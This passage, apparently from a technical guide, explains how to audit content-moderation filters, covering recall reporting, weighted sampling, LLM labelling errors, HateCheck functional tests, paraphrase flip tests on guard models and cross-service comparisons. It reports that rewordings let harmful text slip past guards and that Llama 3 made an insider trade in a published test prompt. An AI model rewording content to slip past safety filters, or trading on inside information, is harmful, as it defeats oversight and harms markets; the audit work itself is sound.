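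The regulation still doesn't prescribe a sampling method or require a confidence interval. It refers to recall "for automatically removed content", which is an odd phrase because recall depends on content that the system did not remove. Platforms may also describe their errors with other measures, whose names are easy to confuse. In the example, the "miss rate" is 25% and the "false omission rate", the share of unflagged texts that break the policy, is 0.2%. Wei and colleagues call the false omission rate the "false negative rate", which in the regulation is another name for the miss rate.

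This freedom led to widely varying figures in the first reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight large platforms. X reported 99% recall, TikTok 94% and Instagram 73%. Facebook reported 52% recall but 100% accuracy. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements.

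X reports catching almost twice as large a share of violations as Facebook, but the figures can't safely be compared because the platforms may have measured recall on different pools of content. A platform that looks only at posts that users reported, for example, leaves out every miss that nobody reported. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the new format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take. Recall is not yet as easy to compare. Agarwal and colleagues add that the rules don't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform can publish a low figure without having missed any goal.

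### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates every day how much of what its users see breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run for over a year. Most of the posts are images, but the sampling method works just as well for text.

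Instead of dividing posts into groups, the system gives each post its own chance of selection. The chance is proportional to a weight:

weight = viewsᵃ × (scoreᵇ + a small constant)

The score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. Pinterest sets both a and b to 1, so a post with a score of 0.8 is about twenty times as likely to enter the sample as a post with the same number of views and a score of 0.04. The small constant gives even a post with a score near zero some chance of selection. Setting a and b to 0 would produce an ordinary random sample.

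A language model labels the selected posts, and the system then corrects for uneven sampling by dividing each post's views by its chance of selection. The estimated rate is the total of these weighted views for the violating posts divided by the total for all sampled posts. The stratified sample is weighted in the same way, with each label counting for 982 texts in the low-score group and 9.92 texts in the high-score group. Violations made up 5% of that sample before weighting, about 25 times too high, and reweighting brought the estimate back to 0.2%.

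The result is the share of all views that went to violating posts, so one violating post with a million views counts as much as a thousand with a thousand views each. This is a sensible way to measure exposure, but an auditor who wants the share of texts that a filter misses should sample only unflagged texts and not weight them by views.

Depending on the policy, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples when posts were weighted by score as when they were weighted by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which about 0.5% of posts broke the policy. With 10,000 labels, raising b from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising b to 4 increased the share to 20%, but the interval became almost three times as wide as at b = 1, because the sample contained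 very few low-score posts and each had so much weight that a handful of them determined the estimate.

When a and b are both 1, views cancel out of the reweighting, so a violation with a score of 0.04 counts about twenty times as much as one with a score of 0.8. The violations that most influence Pinterest's estimate are therefore the ones its own models scored lowest. Partly for this reason, Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises in the estimate with caution. When an alert goes off, the system labels the sample again and people check the most influential violations. These low-scoring violations would be among the most useful cases in the sample for an auditor looking for blind spots.

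Dobi and colleagues also found that their estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. An operator who watched only the reports could easily miss a change in how much harmful content people see.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

According to Dobi and colleagues, labelling with a language model costs about 95% less than human review. At that price, an auditor could afford the 48,000 labels in the example. But a larger sample reduces only sampling error, so it won't correct the bias in the estimate if the labeller makes the same kind of mistake throughout.

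False alarms by the labeller distort the measured rate most when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 views are of violating posts, a true rate of 0.1%, and the labeller catches 90% of these but wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless views. It then marks 900 views correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of the apparent violations are false. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true one, because the 999 false alarms far outnumber the 100 missed violations.

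If the auditor knows both error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as violations. In this case the formula gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers, and estimates r and f from answers that people have also labelled.

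The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Suppose this labeller, rather than people, had found the 4 violations among the 2,000 unflagged texts. The corrected rate would be 0.11%, which implies about 1,100 misses and a recall of 84% instead of 75%. If f were 0.2%, meaning the labeller wrongly marked two harmless texts in every thousand instead of one, the corrected number of misses would be zero and recall would be 100%.

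Measuring f that precisely takes many labelled texts. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 3,000 harmless texts without a single labelling error to show that f is below 0.1%. Validation sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. It estimated f from 94 dissimilar pairs of comments, of which the model got 3 wrong, or 3.2%. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below that figure. This is workable for something common, but it would set every realistic rate of missed violations to zero.

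Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate and suggest applying the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. An auditor with a smaller budget can take the simpler approach of having people check every text that the model marks as a violation. The labeller above would mark about 130 of 48,000 unflagged texts, and checking them would take one person less than an hour and remove nearly all the false alarms. The violations that the labeller misses would remain, and finding them would again require searching a large set of mostly harmless texts.

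The correction also needs a labeller that can tell violations from harmless text reasonably well. When r is close to f, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents. In one test the judge reported no defects, and no formula can recover the true rate from such a result.

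The formula also assumes that r is the same for all violations, which is a more serious problem for measuring blind spots. Suppose the labeller catches 90% of the violations in the validation set but only 45% of those that the filter missed, because both models have trouble with sarcasm. The corrected number of misses will then be half the true number. Dobi and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing their validation posts from the same weighted sample they use for the estimate, so that the error rates apply to the right mix of posts. However, those validation posts may still include very few confident misses.

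### Yield

An auditor can use many things besides a score to decide which unflagged texts to label, such as the presence of rare words. Any such guide should find more misses for the same amount of work than random sampling does. Yield measures this:

yield = (misses found / texts labelled using the guide) / (misses found / texts labelled at random)

Both samples must come from unflagged text. In the example, a random sample of 2,000 texts contained 4 misses. The high-score group had 100 misses in 1,000 texts, which is 50 times the random sample's rate, so its yield is 50. The low-score group had 1 miss in 1,000 texts, a yield of 0.5.

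Yield needs a confidence interval too. Suppose the auditor labels 500 unflagged texts that contain rare words and finds 5 misses. That is a rate of 1%, against 0.2% for random sampling, so the yield is 5. But the two rates are based on only 5 and 4 misses, so the 95% interval for the yield runs from about 1.1 to 25. The guide probably helps, but the auditor can't tell how much.

A high yield also doesn't establish a blind spot, because violations may be more common in the texts that the guide selects. Suppose 3% of the unflagged texts, or 29,760, contain rare words. If 1% of them break the policy, the filter missed about 298 violations with rare words, and the yield is 5 regardless of how many it caught. If it correctly flagged 300 other violations with rare words, its miss rate for the class is 50%, twice the overall rate, and rare words may well mark a blind spot. If it correctly flagged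 2,700, the miss rate is only 10%, and the filter handles rare words better than most text.

The kind of miss a guide finds also matters. Sampling by the filter's own score has an excellent yield, but it mostly finds texts just below the threshold. A guide with a yield of 5 among low-score texts would be more useful for finding blind spots, because random sampling there finds only about one miss per thousand labels. An auditor should report the yield for low-score texts separately.

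A guided sample can't support an overall rate on its own. The 1% found among texts with rare words applies only to those texts, and using it as the rate for all unflagged text would give an estimate of 9,920 misses instead of about 1,984. Reweighting can correct for the guide if the auditor recorded each text's chance of selection and every unflagged text had some chance. If the guide excluded texts without rare words, reweighting can't account for them, and the auditor needs a separate random sample of those texts. Reweighting can't correct a hand-picked collection either, so the auditor needs a random sample there too. Developers who use a guide to choose new training examples, a practice called active learning, can often ignore the problem because they want useful examples rather than a rate.

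## Testing known kinds of language and rewordings with the same meaning

Random sampling finds misses roughly in proportion to how common they are, so a rare kind of wording may not appear in the sample. An auditor who suspects a particular weakness can instead write texts that target it, or reword a text and see whether the filter's verdict changes. Neither method estimates how much policy-breaking text gets through in ordinary use, because the auditor chooses the texts.

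### Short cases and harmless contrasts

A functional test is a set of short cases that all use language in the same way, such as insults phrased as questions. The name comes from software engineering, where a functional test checks a program's output without looking at its code. For a filter, too, the auditor needs only the verdicts. Short cases leave little besides the use of language in question to explain an error. Each should have a harmless contrast that shares some of its wording or structure. For a policy that forbids insults and threats, an auditor might write:

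| Use of language | Breaks the policy | Harmless contrast |
|---|---|---|
| **Negation** | "You have never had an idea worth hearing" | "You are not a nitwit" |
| **Quotation** | "To quote your own teacher, you're a nitwit" | "He called me a nitwit, and I'd like an apology" |
| **Threat without abusive words** | "Lovely house. It would be a shame if something happened to it" | "Lovely house. It would be a shame to sell it" |

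A filter that reacts only to the word "nitwit" would catch one of the three violations and wrongly flag two of the three contrasts.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced *HATECHECK*, a widely used set of functional tests for filters that detect hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and listed 59 uses of language worth testing. They then dropped those that depended on context outside the text and those that people disagreed about, such as jokes, which left 29 tests, 18 with hateful cases and 11 with harmless contrasts.

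Most of the cases come from templates like "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled with the names of seven groups. Ten trained annotators checked the 3,901 cases, with five checking each one. The researchers removed the 22 cases on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates. The final set has 3,728 cases.

They ran the tests on two classifiers of their own and two commercial filters, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are some of the commercial filters' error rates, from December 2020 and January 2021:

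| Test | Correct verdict | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct threats** | Flag | 0% | 95% |
| **Implicit contempt for a group** | Flag | 15% | 100% |
| **Hate that uses a slur** | Flag | 34% | 50% |
| **Harmless swearing** | Allow | 2% | 0% |
| **Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die")** | Allow | 96% | 4% |
| **Quoting hate to condemn it** | Allow | 84% | 20% |
| **Reclaimed slurs** | Allow | 72% | 81% |

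Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Perspective flagged 72% of them, compared with 66% of hateful slurs, though the two tests may contain different mixes of slurs.

Across all the tests, Perspective missed 10.5% of the hateful cases and wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless ones. It got every threat right but 96% of the negated hate cases wrong, so it seems to have reacted to the violent phrase regardless of the word that reversed it. SiftNinja did well on most of the contrasts mainly because it flagged so little, and it missed 91% of the hateful cases.

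The individual percentages are less precise than they would be if all the cases were independent. Perspective's accuracy was 80–81% whichever group a template named, which suggests that it usually gave all seven versions of a template the same verdict. The 140 cases of implicit contempt may therefore give little more information than 20 independent ones. A miss rate of 15% has a 95% interval of about 10–22% if it comes from 21 misses in 140 independent cases, but 3–38% if it comes from 3 misses in 20.

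### New cases, languages and filters

Newer language models make some of the same mistakes. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three general-purpose models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, with various definitions of hate speech. On average, Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the quotations that condemn hate, Mistral 77% and Flan-T5 85%. Mistral also missed 42% of cases of implicit contempt.

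Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, objected that the templates are much simpler than what people write online and ignore how hate differs from group to group. They had GPT-3.5 write new cases for 24 of the tests, leaving out the five on unusual spellings. An inference model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, then checked every case. In the test of negated hate, for example, a case passed only if the inference model found that the text contained a negation and would be hateful without the negation words.

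The check reduced 5,874 cases to 4,731. In the sample that an expert reviewed, 89% of the remaining cases fitted the intended test, compared with 83% before filtering. Jin and colleagues then gave the new cases to HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. HateBERT did worse on them than on HateCheck's original cases in 10 of the 13 hateful tests and better in only one. The difference was as much as 30 percentage points, and many of the cases it missed contained no slurs or swearing. A filter can evidently pass a test made from templates and still miss the same kind of hate in more natural wording.

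However, language models write some kinds of test case badly. For the reclaimed-slur test, GPT-3.5 produced a sentence about being proud of one's identity that contained no slur. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *SEAHateCheck* when they created tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked samples of the model-written cases, and average scores for matching the intended test ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 out of 1 across the four languages. An auditor who uses such cases unchecked may find real misses but attribute them to the wrong kind of language.

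The main part of SEAHateCheck is a set of HateCheck templates that people translated with the help of language models. Local experts chose the groups to cover based partly on each country's laws, and the researchers left out reclaimed slurs, which they considered absent from these languages. Each case that was checked had three native-speaking reviewers. Of 12 models tested without extra training, OpenAI's o3 had the best F1, at 80 to 89 out of 100 across the four languages. As in HateCheck, the models generally did well on threats and slurs, and worst on negated hate and on text that quotes or mentions hate to condemn it.

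*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested eight filters on SGHateCheck, a related set for languages spoken in Singapore. On Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 90, Llama Guard 3 had 86 and the newer Llama Guard 4 had 69. The researchers' own filter, trained mostly on local comments, reached 99. F1 can overstate how well a filter works here because most of the cases are hateful. If about 68% of them are, as in SEAHateCheck, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 81, well above Llama Guard 4's.

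Testing on real posts has its own difficulties, partly because their labels are less certain. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four guards, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled about 59% of the uses as reclaimed, and WildGuard flagged all of those. Agreement with the majority label (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems, so some did slightly worse than chance.

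Part of the disagreement may come from a mismatch between the question and the filter. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted any text it flagged as a harmful request as a hateful use of the slur. ShieldGemma takes a written policy, and when they added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in its violation scores and warn that it may now miss more hateful uses. But the scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for hateful ones, so it may also have become slightly better at distinguishing the two.

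The majority label isn't always right either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced the posts, emphasises that attitudes to reclaimed slurs differ within a community. An auditor can report results separately for posts that nearly everyone agreed on.

### Rewording a text without changing its meaning

A paraphrase test can find a filter's errors without the correct labels that a functional test needs for every case. If two texts mean the same thing and the filter flags only one of them, then one verdict must be wrong.

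Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models in this way. They used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. The same model then reworded each answer, and they discarded any version that it judged to differ in meaning from the original. The guards scored the rest from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold. A high score means that the guard lets the text through, unlike on most of the scales described so far.

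An original answer counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite verdict. The label flip rate is the share of originals that flip. Scores near the threshold flip easily, so Pinneri and Louizos calculated the rate separately for three ranges, or bins, of the original's score:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
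|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| **Llama Guard 3 1B** | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| **Granite Guardian 3.1 8B** | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| **Granite Guardian 3.1 2B** | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| **ShieldGemma 9B** | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| **ShieldGemma 2B** | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The confidently unsafe bin matters most for finding misses. For half the answers in that bin, Llama Guard 3 8B let through at least one paraphrase.

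Fewer than half of all paraphrases may get through, because an answer counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases flips. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 40% of answers would flip with ten paraphrases each (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 64% would with twenty. An auditor should use the same number of paraphrases for every text and also report the share of individual paraphrases that flip.

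The bins are also very different in size. A flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 or so answers, while a rate of 60% could come from three flips in five answers. The smaller Granite Guardian's confidently unsafe bin has a flip rate of 35.71%, which is what 5 flips in 14 answers would give. With those counts, the 95% interval would run from 13% to 65%. The results are good evidence that confident verdicts can flip, but they don't reliably show which guard is most consistent.

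Some flips may also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. In one published example, a guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second instruction would still let authorised people in. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted, people had rated only 64% as at least very similar. When only the judge's most confident answers were accepted, this rose to 92%, but the judge then found just 6.5% of the similar pairs.

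The judge was probably more reliable on the actual paraphrases than on the test pairs, since more of the paraphrases would have kept their meaning. In the test, it accepted 57% of the similar pairs and about 10% of the others. If 80% of the paraphrases kept their meaning, then so did about 96% of those it accepted. Even then, a set of ten accepted paraphrases would include at least one with a changed meaning about 36% of the time. The true figure could be higher because Qwen checked its own paraphrases, and a model that misinterprets a sentence when rewording it may well make the same mistake when checking the result.

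A smaller test avoids this problem by using paraphrases that people wrote and checked. It included about 20 ways to decline a request, and Llama Guard 3 8B gave each an average score of at least 0.96. But most of the wordings scored more than 0.9 below the original refusal on at least one prompt. Phrasing alone can therefore greatly change the score of a harmless refusal.

A filter can have a low flip rate and still miss many harmful texts, because its verdict doesn't flip if it lets through a harmful answer and all its paraphrases. When a paraphrase does flip the verdict, people need to decide which verdict was wrong before the auditor counts the flip as a miss or a false alarm.

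### Training guards to be more consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards on paraphrases, without human labels. They calculated one target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted a small number of added weights so that every paraphrase scored closer to it.

Using the mean of the scores as the target pushed the guards towards labelling everything safe. They flipped their verdicts less often, but their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers with human labels, fell by 0.7 points for the larger guards and 1.3 for the smaller ones.

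The method that worked better chooses the target according to how the scores are distributed. It first converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is near the lower group. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is around the 40th. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.60 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.37 but a 25th percentile of 0.12, so using the percentile keeps the two high scores from making the whole set look safer.

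With this method, the average flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 35% to 7% for ShieldGemma 2B. It also fell for the other four guards. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five of the guards and fell by 0.1 for the smaller Granite Guardian. ShieldGemma still classified only 49% of the answers correctly, so greater consistency did not make it a good filter for that dataset.

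The average flip rates give all three bins equal weight, so a few confidently unsafe answers can count as much as a thousand safe ones. Training can also move answers between bins, which can change a bin's flip rate even if no verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos found an example with temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a constant. They used a constant of 5 for ShieldGemma, which turns a score of 0.98 into 0.69. No score crosses 0.5, so scaling can't add or remove a flip. But ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous bin fell from 50% to 3%, because scaling moved many stable answers into that bin. A fairer comparison would keep each answer in its original bin or report one flip rate for all answers.

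Another test used paraphrases in four styles absent from the guards' training: Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate. Training reduced flips in the confidently unsafe bin for all six guards. But in the confidently safe bin, the flip rate rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13% to 17% for the 1B version, and from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian. If the original verdicts were right, these three guards became more likely to flag harmless text written in an unusual style.

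### Failures that nobody thought to test

Functional tests can find only the failures that someone thought to test for. Röttger and colleagues' interviews helped because people who deal with online hate had seen filters make mistakes, such as flagging people who quote abuse to object to it. But HateCheck has no tests for jokes, hate that depends on the rest of a conversation, or slurs that appeared after 2020. Passing a test shows only that the filter handles the cases in that test. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using HateCheck alongside testing on real posts.

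Paraphrase tests have a similar limit because a language model tends to reword text in the same few ways. The four additional styles add variety, but at least one of them, pirate speech, is rare in real threats. An auditor can get more realistic variation from native speakers, from people who moderate the relevant community, and from misses found by random sampling. The auditor can also base a new functional test on a single confirmed miss, using fresh cases to check whether the filter misses similar texts.

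### When published tests enter training data

Once a test is public, developers may train on it, either deliberately or because it was in text they collected from the web. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained a classifier on half of HateCheck's cases and tested it on others to see what effect this has. It did much better than classifiers trained only on labelled tweets, but giving those classifiers the same training lowered their F1 on real tweets. Training on HateCheck also didn't help with a class of cases they had left out entirely, such as all the tests involving negation.

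Some of what the classifiers learned was wrong. HateCheck includes hateful texts with spaces between the letters but no harmless texts written this way. After training on it, a classifier became almost certain that a tweet asking for a scholarship, also written this way, was hateful.

*Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026) looked for signs that a published test had affected language models, rather than filters. It used 200 versions of a well-known prompt that tempts a model to trade on inside information, all with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Llama 3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but only about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones.

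Henselmans and Libert suspect that the published prompt had entered the models' training data, although the original dataset carried a marker intended to prevent this. But violations also became more common on new versions of about the same length, so length or detail may be part of the explanation. They say the cause remains unknown. The study covers only one scenario, but it shows how misleading a single prompt can be, because Llama 3 looks either very unsafe or almost perfectly safe depending on the version of the prompt.

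Contamination is difficult to prove from scores alone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91% on public prompts but 34% on 145 new ones. The new prompts also relied more on context, so they may have been harder. For a fairer comparison, an auditor can write private cases for the same functional tests, have people check that they are about as difficult as the public ones, and run both sets. A much higher miss rate on the private cases would suggest that the public score is too high. The private cases can be reused in later audits only if they stay private, and sending them to a commercial filter may give its developer a copy.

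## Comparing filters with one another and across groups and languages

An auditor with no particular weakness in mind can run a second filter on the texts that the audited filter passed. If both filters enforce the same policy and the second one flags a text, one verdict must be wrong. People then label the flagged texts, and any that break the policy are the audited filter's misses.

### What two filters miss together

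Suppose 1,000 texts break a rule against insults, 600 of them openly and 400 sarcastically. Two filters each miss 5% of the open insults and 55% of the sarcastic ones, so each misses 30 + 220 = 250 texts, or 25%.

The second filter catches about 127 of the first filter's 250 misses, or roughly half. It catches 75% of violations in general, and at that rate it would have caught about 188. The rate is lower here because most of the misses are sarcastic, and the second filter is bad at sarcasm too. It catches about 28 of the 30 open insults but only 99 of the 220 sarcastic ones.

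The misses that the comparison finds are also a misleading sample. About 22% of them are open insults, compared with 12% of all the first filter's misses, so an auditor who reads them will underestimate the problem with sarcasm. The filters in this example are similar only in that both often miss sarcasm. If they had been trained on the same data, they might miss exactly the same sarcastic texts, and the comparison would then find almost none of them.

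Studies of language models on other tasks suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies.

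Models may make the same errors because their training data overlap, but some questions may also be hard for any model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strong correlations between models' errors on estimation problems, and models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others. None of these studies tested filters, so they don't show how much two filters' misses overlap. An auditor can try to reduce the overlap by choosing a second filter with a different developer, method and training data, but still needs a random sample of the texts that both filters passed.

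### Five commercial services

An auditor who uses texts that people have already labelled can also count the violations that every filter missed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services on four labelled datasets, with over five million queries in all. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain (a collection of short posts) is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which consists of real posts, and ToxiGen, which a language model wrote, contain more implicit hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate.

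| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Comprehend** | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| **Google Natural Language** | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| **Microsoft Azure Content Moderator** | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| **OpenAI moderation** | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| **Perspective** | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

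Every service missed a larger share of the hate in the two implicit datasets than in either explicit one. The gap was largest for Perspective, which missed 20.9% of the hate in Civil Comments and 75.4% in ToxiGen. Google's service missed the least on three of the four datasets, but mainly because it flagged so much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

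Part of Perspective's 75% miss rate is probably due to a high threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, and it flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts with a modest increase in harmless ones flagged. Microsoft's AUC was only 67%, so changing its threshold would have helped much less, and its misses are better evidence of a blind spot.

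The datasets differ in more than how openly they express hate. Civil Comments texts average 48 words and ToxiGen texts 18, so a filter has more context to use on Civil Comments. Civil Comments and Perspective both come from Jigsaw, so Perspective may do well on that dataset partly because it resembles its training data. The comparison is good evidence that these services had trouble with implicit hate, but an auditor can't attribute the whole 54-point gap to implicitness.

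The results reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen are inconsistent. Half the texts were hateful and half were harmless, so accuracy should be the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed. That average is (66.8% + 94.4%) / 2 = 80.6%, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false-alarm rate are right, the miss rate was about 54%, not 33%, and OpenAI drops from first place to third on that dataset. The reported F1 also fits the higher miss rate better. An auditor can check reported accuracy this way in any published table that also gives both error rates and the share of violations.

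The results describe the services as they were between March and August 2024. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the replacement handles several languages instead of only English and no longer has a built-in list of terms, so it may well miss different things. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026. The patterns in the results are still useful for choosing what to test, but the percentages don't show which service to buy now.

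### Which words move the score

To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a text's score. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They treated each word as a player and removed words by replacing them with a placeholder.

Suppose a filter gives the text "lucky nitwit" these scores:

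| Words left in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.10 |
| **"lucky" only** | 0.05 |
| **"nitwit" only** | 0.80 |
| **Both** | 0.60 |

The effect of "nitwit" depends on whether the text already contains "lucky". Adding "nitwit" raises the score by 0.70 without "lucky" (from 0.10 to 0.80) and by 0.55 with it (from 0.05 to 0.60). The Shapley value of "nitwit" is the average over the two orders in which the words could be added, (0.70 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.625. For "lucky", the two effects are −0.05 and −0.20, which average −0.125. The two Shapley values sum to 0.50, the difference between the score of the full text and the score with neither word.

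In a longer text, the calculation averages each word's effect over all possible orders. A text of 20 words has more than a million combinations of present and missing words, so software tests only a selection. Even with this shortcut, Hartmann and colleagues needed over a million queries to analyse just the misclassified texts from two datasets. Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests because they limited queries per second.

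In harmless texts that the services flagged, the words that raised the scores most included names of groups, such as "gay", "muslim" and "hindu". In the hateful ToxiGen texts that the services missed, words like "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores. This suggests that the services partly added up positive and negative words instead of scoring the meaning of the sentence. But the analysis covered only errors, so it can't show whether the services miss hateful texts with positive words more often than those without.

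Two of the researchers also read a sample of 1,086 misses. They classed 19–28% of each service's misses as implicit hate, 8–15% as hate that described its target in a roundabout or unfamiliar way, and another 4–9% as involving positive terms. They saw the word attributions while they chose the categories, so these shares aren't independent evidence for the attributions.

Depending on the service, 19–30% of the misses were texts that the readers considered not hateful or could not classify. This also affects the earlier table, because if a fifth of a service's apparent misses are labelling errors, its true miss rate is noticeably lower than the reported one.

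### A live test on Twitch

The services in that audit return scores to a program. On a social platform, a filter may be one of several layers, and an outsider sees only whether a message appears. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the filter that streamers on the video site Twitch can turn on for their live chat.

Shukla and colleagues set up channels that only they could see, so no member of the public had to read the messages. One automated account posted about 107,000 comments from four datasets. A second recorded the messages that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices of the messages it had held back, with the reasons. Some messages turned up in neither place. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide filter removed them before they reached AutoMod.

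With the discrimination filters at their strictest setting, Twitch stopped 22% of the hateful messages. That average depends heavily on the mix of datasets:

| Dataset | Hateful messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **DynaHate**, which people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| **SBIC** | 19% | 9% |
| **ToxiGen** | 7% | 2% |
| **Implicit Hate Corpus** | 6% | 3% |

Recall in the table is highest on DynaHate, but AutoMod was no more likely to stop a hateful message there than a harmless one. On the two implicit-hate datasets, AutoMod stopped very few messages of either kind.

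A poorly chosen threshold probably doesn't explain the results on implicit hate. Shukla and colleagues ran the Implicit Hate Corpus through AutoMod at every setting, and recall rose only from 5.3% at the most lenient active setting to 6.4% at the strictest. AutoMod apparently scored most of these messages no higher than ordinary chat, although the settings available to streamers may cover only part of the underlying scale.

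Several tests suggest that AutoMod relies on abusive vocabulary. A language model found no swear words in 90% of the hateful messages that got through, but found them in 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod stopped. When the researchers took 110 missed messages and replaced the name of a group in each with a slur for that group, AutoMod stopped all 110. A slur makes a message more hateful, so a higher score is reasonable, but these messages were already hateful without one.

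The same reliance causes false alarms. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in empowering uses when the intent is clear. The researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive expressions, and AutoMod stopped 89.5% of them at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. AutoMod also stopped the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether they were sent alone or with harmless messages between them.

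### Training-data filters and guard models

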